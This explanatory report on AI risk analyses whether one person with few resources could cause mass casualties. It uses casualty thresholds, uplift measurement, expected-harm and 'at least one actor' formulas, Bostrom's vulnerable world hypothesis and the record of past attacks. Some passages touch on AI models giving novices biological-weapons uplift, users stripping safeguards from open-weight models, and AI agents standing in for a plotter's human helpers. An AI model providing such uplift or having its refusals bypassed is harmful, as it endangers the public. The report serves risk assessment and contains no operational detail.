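# Could one person with few resources cause mass casualties, and what does the answer mean for AI risk?

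## The question and the terms used to discuss it

A mass-casualty event is one that kills many people. People who study terrorism and dangerous technologies have long asked whether one capable person could cause such an event with little money and no organisation. The question has recently become a practical one for companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-initiated review, that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025, and that the companies' own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

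The question is about lone actors, meaning one person or a very small group acting without the support of a state or a large organisation. Much of the disagreement about what lone actors can do comes from people answering different questions. Two people can accept all the same facts and give opposite answers because one has fifty deaths in mind and the other a billion, or because one is asking what is possible and the other what is likely.

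### Possible, actual and likely

People who argue about lone actors often conflate three claims: that a single person could in principle kill a very large number of people, that somebody has already done it, and that it becomes likely as tools get better and cheaper.

The claim of possibility requires only a coherent route from one person's act to the harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this kind of argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which proposes that there is some level of technology at which civilisation would almost certainly be devastated unless policing and global governance became far stronger. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Such an argument does not give a date for the harm or its probability in any given year.

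The historical claim depends on the record of attacks, and the absence of an event from that record is weaker evidence than it looks. An event with a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year has about a 45 per cent chance of not happening in 80 years (0.99 to the power of 80). The record also reflects the tools available at the time, so the faster tools change, the less useful it is for predicting the future.

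The claim about likelihood requires the most evidence, because supporting it takes some idea of how many people would try, how often they would fail, and whether defences improve as fast as the means of attack. Even if thousands of people could carry out such an attack, it may never happen because none of them wants to.

### How many deaths

The answer also depends on scale. Three bands keep the cases apart: tens to hundreds of deaths, thousands of deaths, and 100,000 or more.

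For the lowest band, the answer is clearly yes. Omar Mateen killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016. He shared a terrorist organisation's ideology but took no direct instructions from it, so *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a risk model from the research organisation GovAI, counts him as a lone actor.

No lone actor is known to have killed thousands of people in one event. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000, but al-Qaeda recruited, trained and directed the men who carried them out. Righetti puts the plot's cost at about $900,000 after adjusting for inflation, which is less than the maximum budget for a lone actor in the same model. Money alone therefore does not explain why only organisations have killed on this scale so far.

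The recorded events that killed 100,000 people or more were wars, famines, natural disasters, epidemics and acts of states. Nobody claims that a lone actor has killed that many, but people dispute whether better tools could one day allow it. The claim that one person has caused mass casualties can therefore be true at the low end of the scale and false at the high end, while the claim that one person could do so remains open.

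Published work rarely uses these bands. It sets cut-offs instead, and they differ greatly. The lowest are in two American laws on AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) takes as a reference point for comparing AI companies' safety rules. Forecasting surveys use higher ones. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and from people with strong forecasting records, used one cut-off in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and others in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) and in the survey described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues). A separate survey of 272 specialists, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*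 (2026), uses its own scale.

| Source | What it defines | Deaths | Alternative measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, in Anterola and colleagues | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI panel | Major AI-driven harm event | At least 50 | $100 billion in damage |
| Righetti | Epidemic | More than 10,000 within three years | None |
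| Parry and colleagues | Large human-caused outbreak | At least 100,000 | $1 trillion in damage |
| Forecasting Research Institute, biosecurity survey | Human-caused epidemic | More than 100,000 | None |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Catastrophic harm | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion in damage |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI panel | Global catastrophe | More than 10 per cent of the people alive, within five years | None |
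| Bostrom | Devastation of civilisation | At least 15 per cent of world population | World output down by more than half for over a decade |

Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people, more than twenty million times the figure in the American laws. An estimate of the chance of "catastrophe" is of little use unless the reader knows which row it belongs to.

In the money column, a loss of $100 billion is the alternative to 50 deaths in one survey and to a million deaths in another. An event can therefore meet several of these definitions without killing anybody. A very costly computer attack that killed nobody would count as a catastrophe in the survey of 272 specialists, but it would not be a mass-casualty event.

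Mass-casualty events differ in cause as well as size. Parry and colleagues asked about a "human-caused" outbreak, which included accidental and deliberate releases by states or individuals. The chance that a lone actor causes such an outbreak must therefore be smaller than the figure for all human-caused outbreaks.

### Who counts as a capable person with limited means

In Righetti's model, a "lone wolf" is a person or group of up to five people who intend harm and take no direction from a state or terrorist organisation. Their budget runs from $10,000 to $1 million, so "little money" in this literature can mean far more than most people could raise, though it is still tiny compared with what a state spends.

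Within that boundary, Righetti distinguishes two types. Non-experts have at most an undergraduate degree and a basic set-up at home. Highly skilled individuals have doctorates in a relevant subject and may be able to use a university's facilities. Ted Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber" and one of Righetti's examples of a lone wolf, had a doctorate in mathematics, which is not relevant to most of the fields that worry people now, so he would count as a novice in them.

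A trained insider differs from both a clever amateur and a cult. Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist whom the FBI suspected of sending the deadly letters of 2001, already had the training and workplace that a self-taught novice lacks. Such insiders are few, and their employers know who they are and can vet them. Novices are numerous and nobody keeps a list of them, but nearly all lack the skill.

A cult can divide the work and pool its members' money, but it also has more people who might talk or attract attention. Righetti leaves out Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, because more than five of its members worked on weapons. The cult spent an estimated $60 million or so on those weapons, adjusted for inflation, which is sixty times the ceiling for a lone actor. The successes and failures of such a group are only a rough guide to what one person could do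 alone.

AI could also affect the types differently. Righetti distinguishes the spread of existing skills to more people from a rise in what the most skilled can do, and focuses on the spread. Lone actors are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has more room to improve their chances.

### Physical and informational routes

Harm can travel by a physical route, through matter, or by an informational route, through computers, messages or the publication of dangerous knowledge. Someone who sets fire to a neighbour's shed causes harm by the physical route, and the fire spreads only as far as there is something to burn. If someone phones a school with a false warning of an attack, the harm travels by the informational route, as hundreds of people hurry out of the building and some may get hurt on the stairs.

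Informational routes can also cause physical injuries, but only when a person or a machine acts on the message. Messages are easy to copy and can cross the world in a second, so they can reach a huge number of people, but a message that frightens millions may injure no one. Publishing dangerous knowledge combines the informational and physical routes, since the publisher spreads information and somebody else does the physical harm, perhaps years later.

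### Language models, agents and uplift

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to do language tasks, such as answering questions, translating or writing computer code. Developers train it instead of writing its rules by hand. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers give the program examples and adjust the strength of millions or billions of internal connections, called weights, whenever it makes a mistake. A second stage of training then refines the model for use, partly by rewarding the outputs that people prefer.

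A language model on its own produces text. An AI agent is a model combined with software that lets it plan several steps ahead, use tools such as a web browser, and act on a computer to reach a goal. If someone asks about train times, a language model writes an answer, whereas an agent can look up the timetable and buy the ticket. The difference matters for this report because an agent could do part of an attacker's work as well as give advice.

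Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with an AI system than with the internet and other existing tools alone. Researchers measure it by setting two comparable groups the same task and giving only one group the AI system.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents that organisations use the word "uplift" inconsistently. RAND, an American research organisation, applies it to any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, ties it to harmful tasks and malicious users. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and has used it for the improvement of one version of a model over another, which doesn't involve human performance. To understand a claim that a model "provides uplift", a reader needs to know who or what improved, at what, and compared with what.

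The point of comparison is the part most likely to shift. Many of the capability thresholds at which developers promise stronger safeguards do not specify whether the person in the comparison already has help from AI. If the existing tools include last year's model, each new model may add only a little help, even as the total help from AI grows large. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy with a stricter test, in which the threshold depends on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model could help a great deal and still stay below that threshold if some other tool would have helped as much.

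### Attempts, success and harm

Most quantitative work on the subject starts from one product:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Anterola and colleagues apply the product to misuse, meaning harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause. They calculate it for each route to harm and add the results. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, apply the same product to catastrophic terrorism and call its terms attempt rate, success rate and severity. Their attempt rate is the number of attempts in a given period. Elsewhere in this report, "attempt rate" means the share of people able to cause a given harm who try to do so in a given year. Multiplying that share by the number of able people gives the number of attempts that year.

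In an invented example, ten attempts a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of success and 1,000 deaths if it succeeds, give an expected 100 deaths a year. If an AI system raised the number of attempts to 15 and the chance of success to 2 per cent, the expected toll would rise to 300. The toll would triple even though neither factor more than doubled, because the factors are multiplied. The AI system's contribution would be the additional 200 expected deaths a year.

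The chance that an attack succeeds is often the product of the chances of its steps. If an attack has four steps, and each has a one in two chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the attack has a one in sixteen chance of success. An AI system that made one step certain to succeed would raise that only to one in eight. Large uplift on a single task can therefore change the chance of harm by much less, while modest help at every step can change it by more.

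Anterola and colleagues add a multiplier for how a developer releases a model. The multiplier is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's own service, and less than 1 if only approved users can. It can be more than 1 for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because users can remove its safeguards.

One weakness of the formula is that it averages. It gives the same result for a guaranteed loss of 100 lives every year as for a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing 100,000, although few governments would treat the two alike. Calculating the product separately for each casualty band avoids most of this problem.

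The factors also affect one another. Kempkey and colleagues treat the desire to attack as a barrier separate from skill, materials and organisation, which is useful for tracing where AI might have an effect. But a tool that makes success look easier may lead people to try who otherwise never would have. If those people are less able than the ones who would have tried anyway, the average chance of success could fall even as the number of successes rises.

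After the general argument for concern and the record of past attacks, the report covers each factor in turn: who would try, what stops them, how far harm can spread through information, and what AI adds. It then estimates the product of these factors numerically.

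## Why many capable people and easy destruction would add up to disaster

No lone actor has ever killed 100,000 people, so there are no past cases to count. People who worry about such an attack argue instead that if enough people could do something terrible, one of them eventually would, even if almost none of them wanted to. Bostrom gives the fullest version of this argument, and he begins with an invented history.

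### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the process that drives atomic bombs. The bombs turned out to need material that is very hard and expensive to produce. Nine states now have them and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group or private person has ever had one. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a few ordinary household objects.

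In this version, Szilard sees the danger at once and wants other physicists to stop publishing. Few of them will listen unless he explains why, and explaining would spread the secret. Suppose he persuades President Roosevelt anyway, and the government bans nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. The physicists who lose their jobs wonder what was so dangerous, and some of them work it out. Scientists in other countries discover it independently. The government could try to confiscate the materials, but they are in every building in the country.

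Once the secret is out, Bostrom expects nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who "just want to 'see what would happen'" to destroy many cities. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, the survivors live without electricity and under constant surveillance, and the authorities execute people for owning forbidden materials. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight a nuclear civil war, and anyone who later rebuilds civilisation will discover the same secret again.

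Nuclear bombs are hard to build because physics happens to make them so, not because anyone in 1933 planned it. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most balls are white, meaning beneficial, and some are grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than care. He admits that the comparison is too simple, since inventors often have clues about what they will find.

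### What the argument needs

The thought experiment describes a world in which destruction is easy. Applying it to the real world requires the further premise that, if technology keeps developing, some discovery will put devastation within reach of individuals or small groups. Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability. His vulnerable world hypothesis also covers technologies that give states an incentive to strike first and technologies that lead millions of people to do a little damage each, so it could be true even if no lone actor ever became very dangerous.

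The other premises are about society, and Bostrom groups them under the name "semi-anarchic default condition". It has three features:

- *Limited preventive policing.* States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- *Limited global governance.* Countries have no reliable way to solve shared problems when vital interests are at stake. With lone actors, one badly policed country could endanger all the others.
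- *Diverse motivations.* Many people act largely from self-interest, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

The two limits on government are hard to dispute. Even well-run states that try hard to prevent murder don't prevent all of it. The residual is more speculative. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it and would not be deterred by punishment, which would mean more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. He offers no count, but argues that human character and circumstances vary so much that somebody will choose almost any action, however self-defeating. He sees many of the same motives in malicious hackers, though he accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than break into a computer.

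The argument depends most on the premise about technology, which has the least evidence behind it, so Bostrom leaves the hypothesis open. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen describes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which says it is extremely unlikely that any discovery will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range with many positions in between.

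Nielsen argues that an easy route to ruin could exist even though nobody has stumbled on it, because accident explores only a tiny fraction of what is possible, while people who understand how something works can search for such a route directly. This makes it unwise to call such a discovery impossible, but it gives no reason to think one is likely. Nielsen adds that whether such a route exists depends on the state of the world as well as the laws of physics, since defences could reduce an otherwise ruinous discovery to a nuisance.

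### How easy and how destructive

The easier a destructive act is, the less destructive it has to be to threaten civilisation, and vice versa. Bostrom illustrates this with variations on his story. If anybody could make a powerful bomb in an afternoon, civilisation would clearly be vulnerable. If a small bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to make, most cities would probably survive, although a group like al-Qaeda would become much more dangerous. If the work still took five such people a year but a single success would kill billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

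These cases need very different numbers of attackers. Reaching Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths would take some 1,200 attacks that each killed a million people, or two that each killed a billion. The 1,200 attackers would not need to know one another or agree on anything. In the easy nukes story, no single person can devastate civilisation, but it falls because hundreds of people each destroy a city for their own reasons.

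### The chance that at least one person acts

Suppose that N people are able to cause a catastrophe, and that each has the same probability p of causing it in a given year. The chance that one particular person does not is 1 − p. If they all act independently, the chance that none of them does is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, which gives:

chance of at least one act in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^N

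The table sets p at one in a million.

| People able to act | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years | Time until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent | About 690 years |
| 100,000 | 9.5 per cent | 63 per cent | About 7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 63 per cent | More than 99.99 per cent | About 8 months |

Here p is the chance of a successful act, which is the attempt rate multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If one able person in 100,000 tries each year and one attempt in ten succeeds, p is one in a million.

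*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses this formula to model how long civilisations last. The time until the chance of a disaster reaches 50 per cent is about 0.7 divided by N × p. If N grows by 1 per cent a year, a wait of 600 years falls to about 190. Sotos counts in N only people who have everything they need to carry out the act. For nuclear weapons he puts the number at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, although many more people know how such weapons work. A good defence lowers N because it leaves fewer people able to succeed.

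*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies the model to about 180,000 people, the number who had written at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, civilisation would have an even chance of ending within 3.8 years. Both inputs are assumptions, because somebody who has written five articles may not be able to end civilisation, and nobody measured the one-in-a-million chance. With these figures, civilisation would have had only a 14 per cent chance of lasting from the end of 2015 to the end of 2026. It did last, so at least one of them is probably too high.

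### When the simple formula misleads

The formula is most likely to mislead when p changes along with N. Suppose the number of able people rises from 1,000 to a million. If p falls a thousandfold, the yearly chance stays at 0.1 per cent. This could happen if everyone who wanted to do harm already had the means, so that none of the newcomers wanted to. If p falls only tenfold, the yearly chance rises to 9.5 per cent. p could also rise, because the first people with a dangerous skill are often professionals whose employers have vetted them, and nobody will have vetted the next million. Sotos's extreme case is a person who acquires the ability in order to use it. That person's p is 1, so the number of peaceful people with the same skill makes no difference.

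People also copy one another, so attacks may come in clusters. Bostrom expects one attack to give others the idea, since everybody would then have heard that it could be done. A million people with a p of one in a million commit one act a year on average, and the chance of at least one act in a given year is 63 per cent. If the average stayed the same but the acts always came in clusters of ten, there would be a cluster about every ten years, and that chance would fall to 9.5 per cent. Clustering therefore lowers the risk from a harm that needs only one success, and raises the risk from a harm that needs many successes close together.

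Uncertainty about p makes a bigger difference. Suppose p is equally likely to be two in a million or zero. The average is still one in a million, but the yearly chance that at least one of a million people does it drops to 43 per cent. However long the world waits, the chance never passes 50 per cent, because there is an even chance that nobody would ever do it. The claim that somebody will do it eventually therefore holds only if p is above zero. Sotos writes that spreading p around an average makes survival less likely, which is correct if p varies from person to person but wrong if the uncertainty is about everyone at once.

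Bostrom argues that the exact size of the apocalyptic residual hardly matters. He estimates that halving it would cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether it would take one attacker, a hundred or ten thousand to devastate civilisation. He treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the residual saves civilisation only if the number needed lies between half the residual and the whole of it. That range spans about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5 to 10 per cent of the possibilities if they span three to six powers of ten.

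This reasoning assumes the technology has spread to nearly everybody. At an earlier stage, when 1,000 people have the ability and the yearly chance of disaster is 0.1 per cent, halving p halves the risk. Bostrom accepts a version of this point, since he thinks screening the staff of a few laboratories could help while a new technology is still hard to use.

### Joy's essay and the bet between Rees and Pinker

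Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made much of the same argument before Bostrom did, in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He wrote that the most destructive weapons of the twentieth century had required rare materials, closely guarded information or large-scale work. He expected genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) to require none of these, so knowledge alone would be enough. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and warned of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

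Joy added self-replication, which the formula leaves out. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, something that copies itself can keep spreading, so the size of the harm no longer depends on the effort that went into it. He did not estimate how many people would have the knowledge or how many would use it. His claim that knowledge alone is enough is also much stronger than the argument requires, and it implies that practical skill is unnecessary.

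The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity even odds of getting through the century (Yetman, 2026, *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*). He also predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that an episode of "bioterror or bioerror" would begin by the end of 2020 and cause a million casualties within six months. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. He expected thousands or even millions of people to be capable of causing such a disaster by then.

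The psychologist Steven Pinker took the bet in 2017 for $400, with the winnings to go to charity. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), which the two men wrote together, sets out both positions. Pinker thinks that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a small fraction of those have the knowledge, skill and discipline to bring it about. He adds that complicated plots tend to fail through mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance. In the formula, he thinks N and p are both small. Rees fears the "deranged loner" more than terrorist groups, because groups with specific aims have reason to avoid a weapon whose spread they cannot predict. He replies to Pinker's point about failed plots that "even one feat is too many if its damage cascades globally".

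Covid-19 then passed the threshold of a million casualties, and the bet came to depend on whether the pandemic had begun with a laboratory accident, since a natural one did not count. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two agreed to wait for better evidence. The science writer Matt Ridley, who thinks Rees was right, reported in December 2024 that they had since agreed Rees would win if two of eleven named public health agencies had called a laboratory leak more likely than not by the end of that year. Ridley expected none to do so.

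In *Betting men*, a letter replying to Ridley, Pinker (2024) called the original bet "too-vague-to-settle". He explained that he and Rees had borrowed a criterion and a deadline from the forecasting site Metaculus, and agreed that winning would not resolve the scientific question. He expected to win even though he had told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak, the bet's central claim, at 0.6.

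The evidence since then is mixed. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with "low confidence". A World Health Organization advisory group reported in June 2025 that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, according to *COVID's origins*, written by 23 of the group's 27 original members.

Neither answer would tell us much about lone actors. A laboratory leak would be an accident at an institution. An animal origin would mean that no man-made catastrophe happened from 2017 to 2020, but even if the chance of such a catastrophe were 9.5 per cent a year, there would have been about a two-in-three chance of none in those four years.

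### Is technology making individuals more destructive?

The economist Robin Hanson's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) replied to an early version of Bostrom's paper. Many people in the technology world were then warning that guns, germs, computer hacking and other means of harm were letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage. Hanson had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of them. He quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher who had looked for one and found no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

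This is a good objection to Joy, who wrote in 2000 that the new dangers were already widely within the reach of individuals. It is weaker against Bostrom, whose argument concerns a discovery that nobody has made yet. A graph of harm by individuals would also have looked flat in the easy nukes story until the year the method became known. But this defence protects the hypothesis from almost any evidence, since no quiet period, however long, could count against it. Anyone who claims that the danger is close needs other evidence, such as tests of what untrained people can now do.

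Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that policy built on an extreme and unlikely scenario may go wrong. Such scenarios exist on both sides, since a lone attacker might end civilisation, but so might a world government powerful enough to stop every lone attacker. Bostrom grants that surveillance and global government carry serious dangers, but barely discusses them in the paper because he considers them well known. Hanson argues that some of these dangers may be as novel as the technologies, and that nobody can compare the two risks after studying only one.

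### Helpers who might refuse

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the premise about technology. In *Myth of the Lone Villain*, first published in 2012 and since updated, he proposes that one person's power to kill others has not increased over time. He asked weapons experts how many people one person working alone could kill, and their answers were in the hundreds for both old and new methods. He argues that killing on a larger scale is complicated and needs many people, and that a plan meets more resistance the more people it needs.

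The at-least-one formula supports him here, because each added helper also raises the chance that at least one will back out or tell somebody. If each helper has a one in five chance of doing so, the chance that none does is about one in nine with ten helpers and about one in 70,000 with fifty. These numbers are invented, but they show why having many helpers can be a weakness.

Kelly's own figures are less convincing. He divides the deaths from an attack by the number of people involved and finds that the ratio stays low. The 19 hijackers of 11 September killed about 150 people each, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people and caused perhaps one to three deaths for each of them. But he counts the people who built the bombs and not those who built the airliners. Developing a technology can take thousands of people who would never agree to murder,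 and somebody else can then misuse it without their consent. Kelly replies that society makes products safer as they mature. He also writes that nobody can make complex technology without society's support, "at least in the beginning", which leaves open whether that support is still needed later.

AI agents could weaken his point further. In a passage he added about them, he allows that cheap superhuman AI might one day replace the hundreds of people a lone villain would otherwise need, but he answers that society could use the same AI to identify and block the abuse. This answer concedes much of his original claim, which was that large plots fail because the people inside them resist. If software does those people's work, safety depends on someone outside the plot noticing it, and Bostrom considers that kind of preventive policing too weak.

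How far the point weakens depends on which helpers AI can replace. In the invented example, the chance that nobody backs out would rise from one in 70,000 to one in nine if AI replaced forty of the fifty helpers. A language model can take over writing, planning and computer work, but it cannot replace everyone who has to sell, deliver or handle something, and any of those people may become suspicious.

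AI systems can also refuse, since developers train them to turn down dangerous requests, but their refusals are not independent as people's are. If one of fifty copies of a model will help with a task, the other forty-nine probably will too, so fifty copies are closer to one chance of refusal than to fifty. An open-weight model may not refuse at all once a user has removed its safeguards. However, a company that runs a model on its own computers has an advantage over a human accomplice, because it can look for warning signs across all its users at once.

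Kelly's symmetry between attackers and defenders also depends on the kind of harm. Defenders have far more money and people than a lone actor, so with equally good AI they could expect to stop most attempts. That would be enough to save civilisation from a harm that takes hundreds of separate successful attacks, but not from one that could spread around the world after a single success.

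## What past attacks show

The argument so far has relied on thought experiments and invented numbers, which real attacks can help check. Past attacks provide fairly good evidence about whether one person with few resources could kill tens or hundreds of people, but almost none about whether one could kill 100,000.

### The record by number of deaths

The table lists some of the deadliest attacks by one or two people since 1990, with smaller and larger events for comparison. The tolls do not include the attackers.

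| Event | Deaths | Who carried it out | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | 5 | One person, according to the FBI | Died before any trial |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | 13 | The cult Aum Shinrikyo | Japan executed 13 members |
| New Orleans, 2025 | 14 | One person | Police killed him |
| Orlando, 2016 | 49 | One person | Police killed him |
| Oslo and Utøya, Norway, 2011 | 77 | One person | In prison |
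| Nice, France, 2016 | 86 | One attacker | Police killed him |
| Germanwings flight 9525, 2015 | 149 | One person | Died in the crash |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 168 | Two people | The United States executed one and imprisoned the other |
| Daegu, South Korea, 2003 | 192 | One person | Died in prison |
| Southern Israel, 7 October 2023 | About 1,200 | Hamas and allied groups | Israel killed many of them in the war that followed |
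| United States, 11 September 2001 | Nearly 3,000 | 19 al-Qaeda hijackers | Died in the attacks |

The highest toll here for one person acting alone is 192, in Daegu. The true maximum may be somewhat higher, because investigators disagree about whether a pilot deliberately caused certain air disasters. Either way, it is in the hundreds, which fits what weapons experts told Kevin Kelly. A lone actor would have to kill about 500 times as many people as in Daegu to reach the highest band.

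### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had much greater resources than any lone actor, yet it killed far fewer people than it wanted to. In *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (CTC Sentinel), the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen (2026) writes that Aum had tens of thousands of followers, received hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, and recruited some of the best scientists in Japan. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. Bergen concludes that Aum could cause mass disruption by spreading panic, but not mass destruction.

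If an organisation like that killed 13 people, a lone actor with less money and no team of scientists would presumably kill fewer. But one group's failure three decades ago is weak evidence about everyone who might try later. The Islamic State is a second case. At its height it had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, yet Bergen finds that it never built an effective programme for such weapons either.

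Anthrax letters sent to American journalists and members of Congress in the weeks after 11 September 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that a trained insider, Bruce Ivins, was solely responsible, but he died in 2008, so no court has tested that conclusion. The letters are still the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, but their toll is below the lowest casualty band.

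Bergen points out that Omar Mateen, whom no terrorist group had trained, killed about ten times as many people in Orlando as the anthrax letters did, even though Ivins was one of the country's leading specialists. Expertise evidently does not guarantee a high death toll. But the five deaths don't show the most that an expert could cause, because nobody knows how many people the sender wanted to kill.

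### Why a few attacks cause most of the deaths

Most terrorist attacks kill few people or none, while a handful kill hundreds or thousands. Statisticians call this pattern heavy-tailed, meaning that events far above the average are rare, but not nearly as rare as they would be for something like human height. The average is therefore a poor guide to individual cases. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) illustrates this with height. If Americans had roughly their present average height but a heavy-tailed spread, nearly 60,000 of them would be as tall as the tallest man on record (2.72 metres), one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

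Terrorist attacks resemble that imaginary population. In the data that Clauset and colleagues used, a deadly attack killed 4.35 people on average. The attack on New York on 11 September killed 2,749, about 7 per cent of all the deaths from the 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968. The imbalance can be greater in a single country. The magazine Skeptic calculated that terrorism killed 70.3 people a year in the United States over nearly five decades, but 7.8 a year if 11 September is left out, so almost nine-tenths of the deaths happened on that day.

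Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. For attacks that killed at least ten people, they found that a simple rule called a power law fits the data:

chance that an attack kills at least x people = a constant ÷ x^1.4

According to this rule, attacks that kill at least 100 people are about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 10, and attacks that kill at least 1,000 are 25 times rarer again. Because the rare large attacks kill so many more people, the deadliest tenth of the attacks covered by the rule would cause about half of the deaths.

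To test whether 11 September was a freak event, Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack from the data, which left a toll of about 500 in Sinjar, Iraq, as the largest. They fitted several curves to the remaining attacks and estimated an 11 to 35 per cent chance, depending on the curve, that at least one attack in 40 years would kill 2,749 people or more. Under one curve, a power law, each deadly attack had only about a 1 in 37,000 chance of being that large, but there were more than 13,000 deadly attacks. Data from before 11 September alone gave a similar result, so an analyst in the summer of 2001 could have seen that an attack several times worse than any earlier one was quite possible.

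*Flexible model for varying levels of zeros and outliers in count data* (2025) finds the same heavy-tailed pattern in attacks in Afghanistan from 1973 to 2020, so the pattern does not depend on the September 11 attacks. Most years in a heavy-tailed record will have fewer casualties than the long-run average, so quiet years are weak evidence of safety.

The rule is much less reliable for attacks larger than any in the data. It implies that an attack killing 100,000 people would be about 150 times rarer than one the size of the New York attack, but no recorded attack is close enough to that size to check this. The data also combine attacks by lone actors and large organisations, with both conventional and unconventional weapons. A harm that copies itself, as Joy feared, might follow a different rule.

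Clauset and Woodard also assume that the process behind the attacks stays roughly steady, but they doubt it will in the long run, partly because technology changes. The number of deadly attacks per year rose about twentyfold between 1999 and 2006, mostly because of the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan. *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (2026) drops this assumption and treats deaths from terrorism as a process whose rate can change, with one event making others more likely for a time. Such a model can adjust to a change once it appears in the data, but it cannot predict an invention.

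### Two decades of exaggerated fear

Bergen recounts that after 11 September 2001, the US government expected terrorists to use weapons of mass destruction next. The anthrax letters added to this fear because their slogans, such as "Death to America", made them look like the work of foreign terrorists. The CIA learned that Osama bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist, and in November 2001 bin Laden told a journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit.

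Al-Qaeda had a real interest in weapons of mass destruction. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) recounts that US forces in Afghanistan found laboratories, plans and recordings of experiments. But the group had achieved little, and Bergen thinks bin Laden's boast about having nuclear material was almost certainly false.

The exaggeration contributed to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States launched in the mistaken belief that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might pass them to al-Qaeda. Bergen puts the deaths from the invasion and the civil war that followed at some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. The war also brought some of Saddam's former officials together with al-Qaeda members, and the group they formed later used crude chemical weapons, with little effect. Bergen also lists people in Britain, Germany and India who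 tried to produce a toxin between 2003 and 2025, but none of them used it in an attack.

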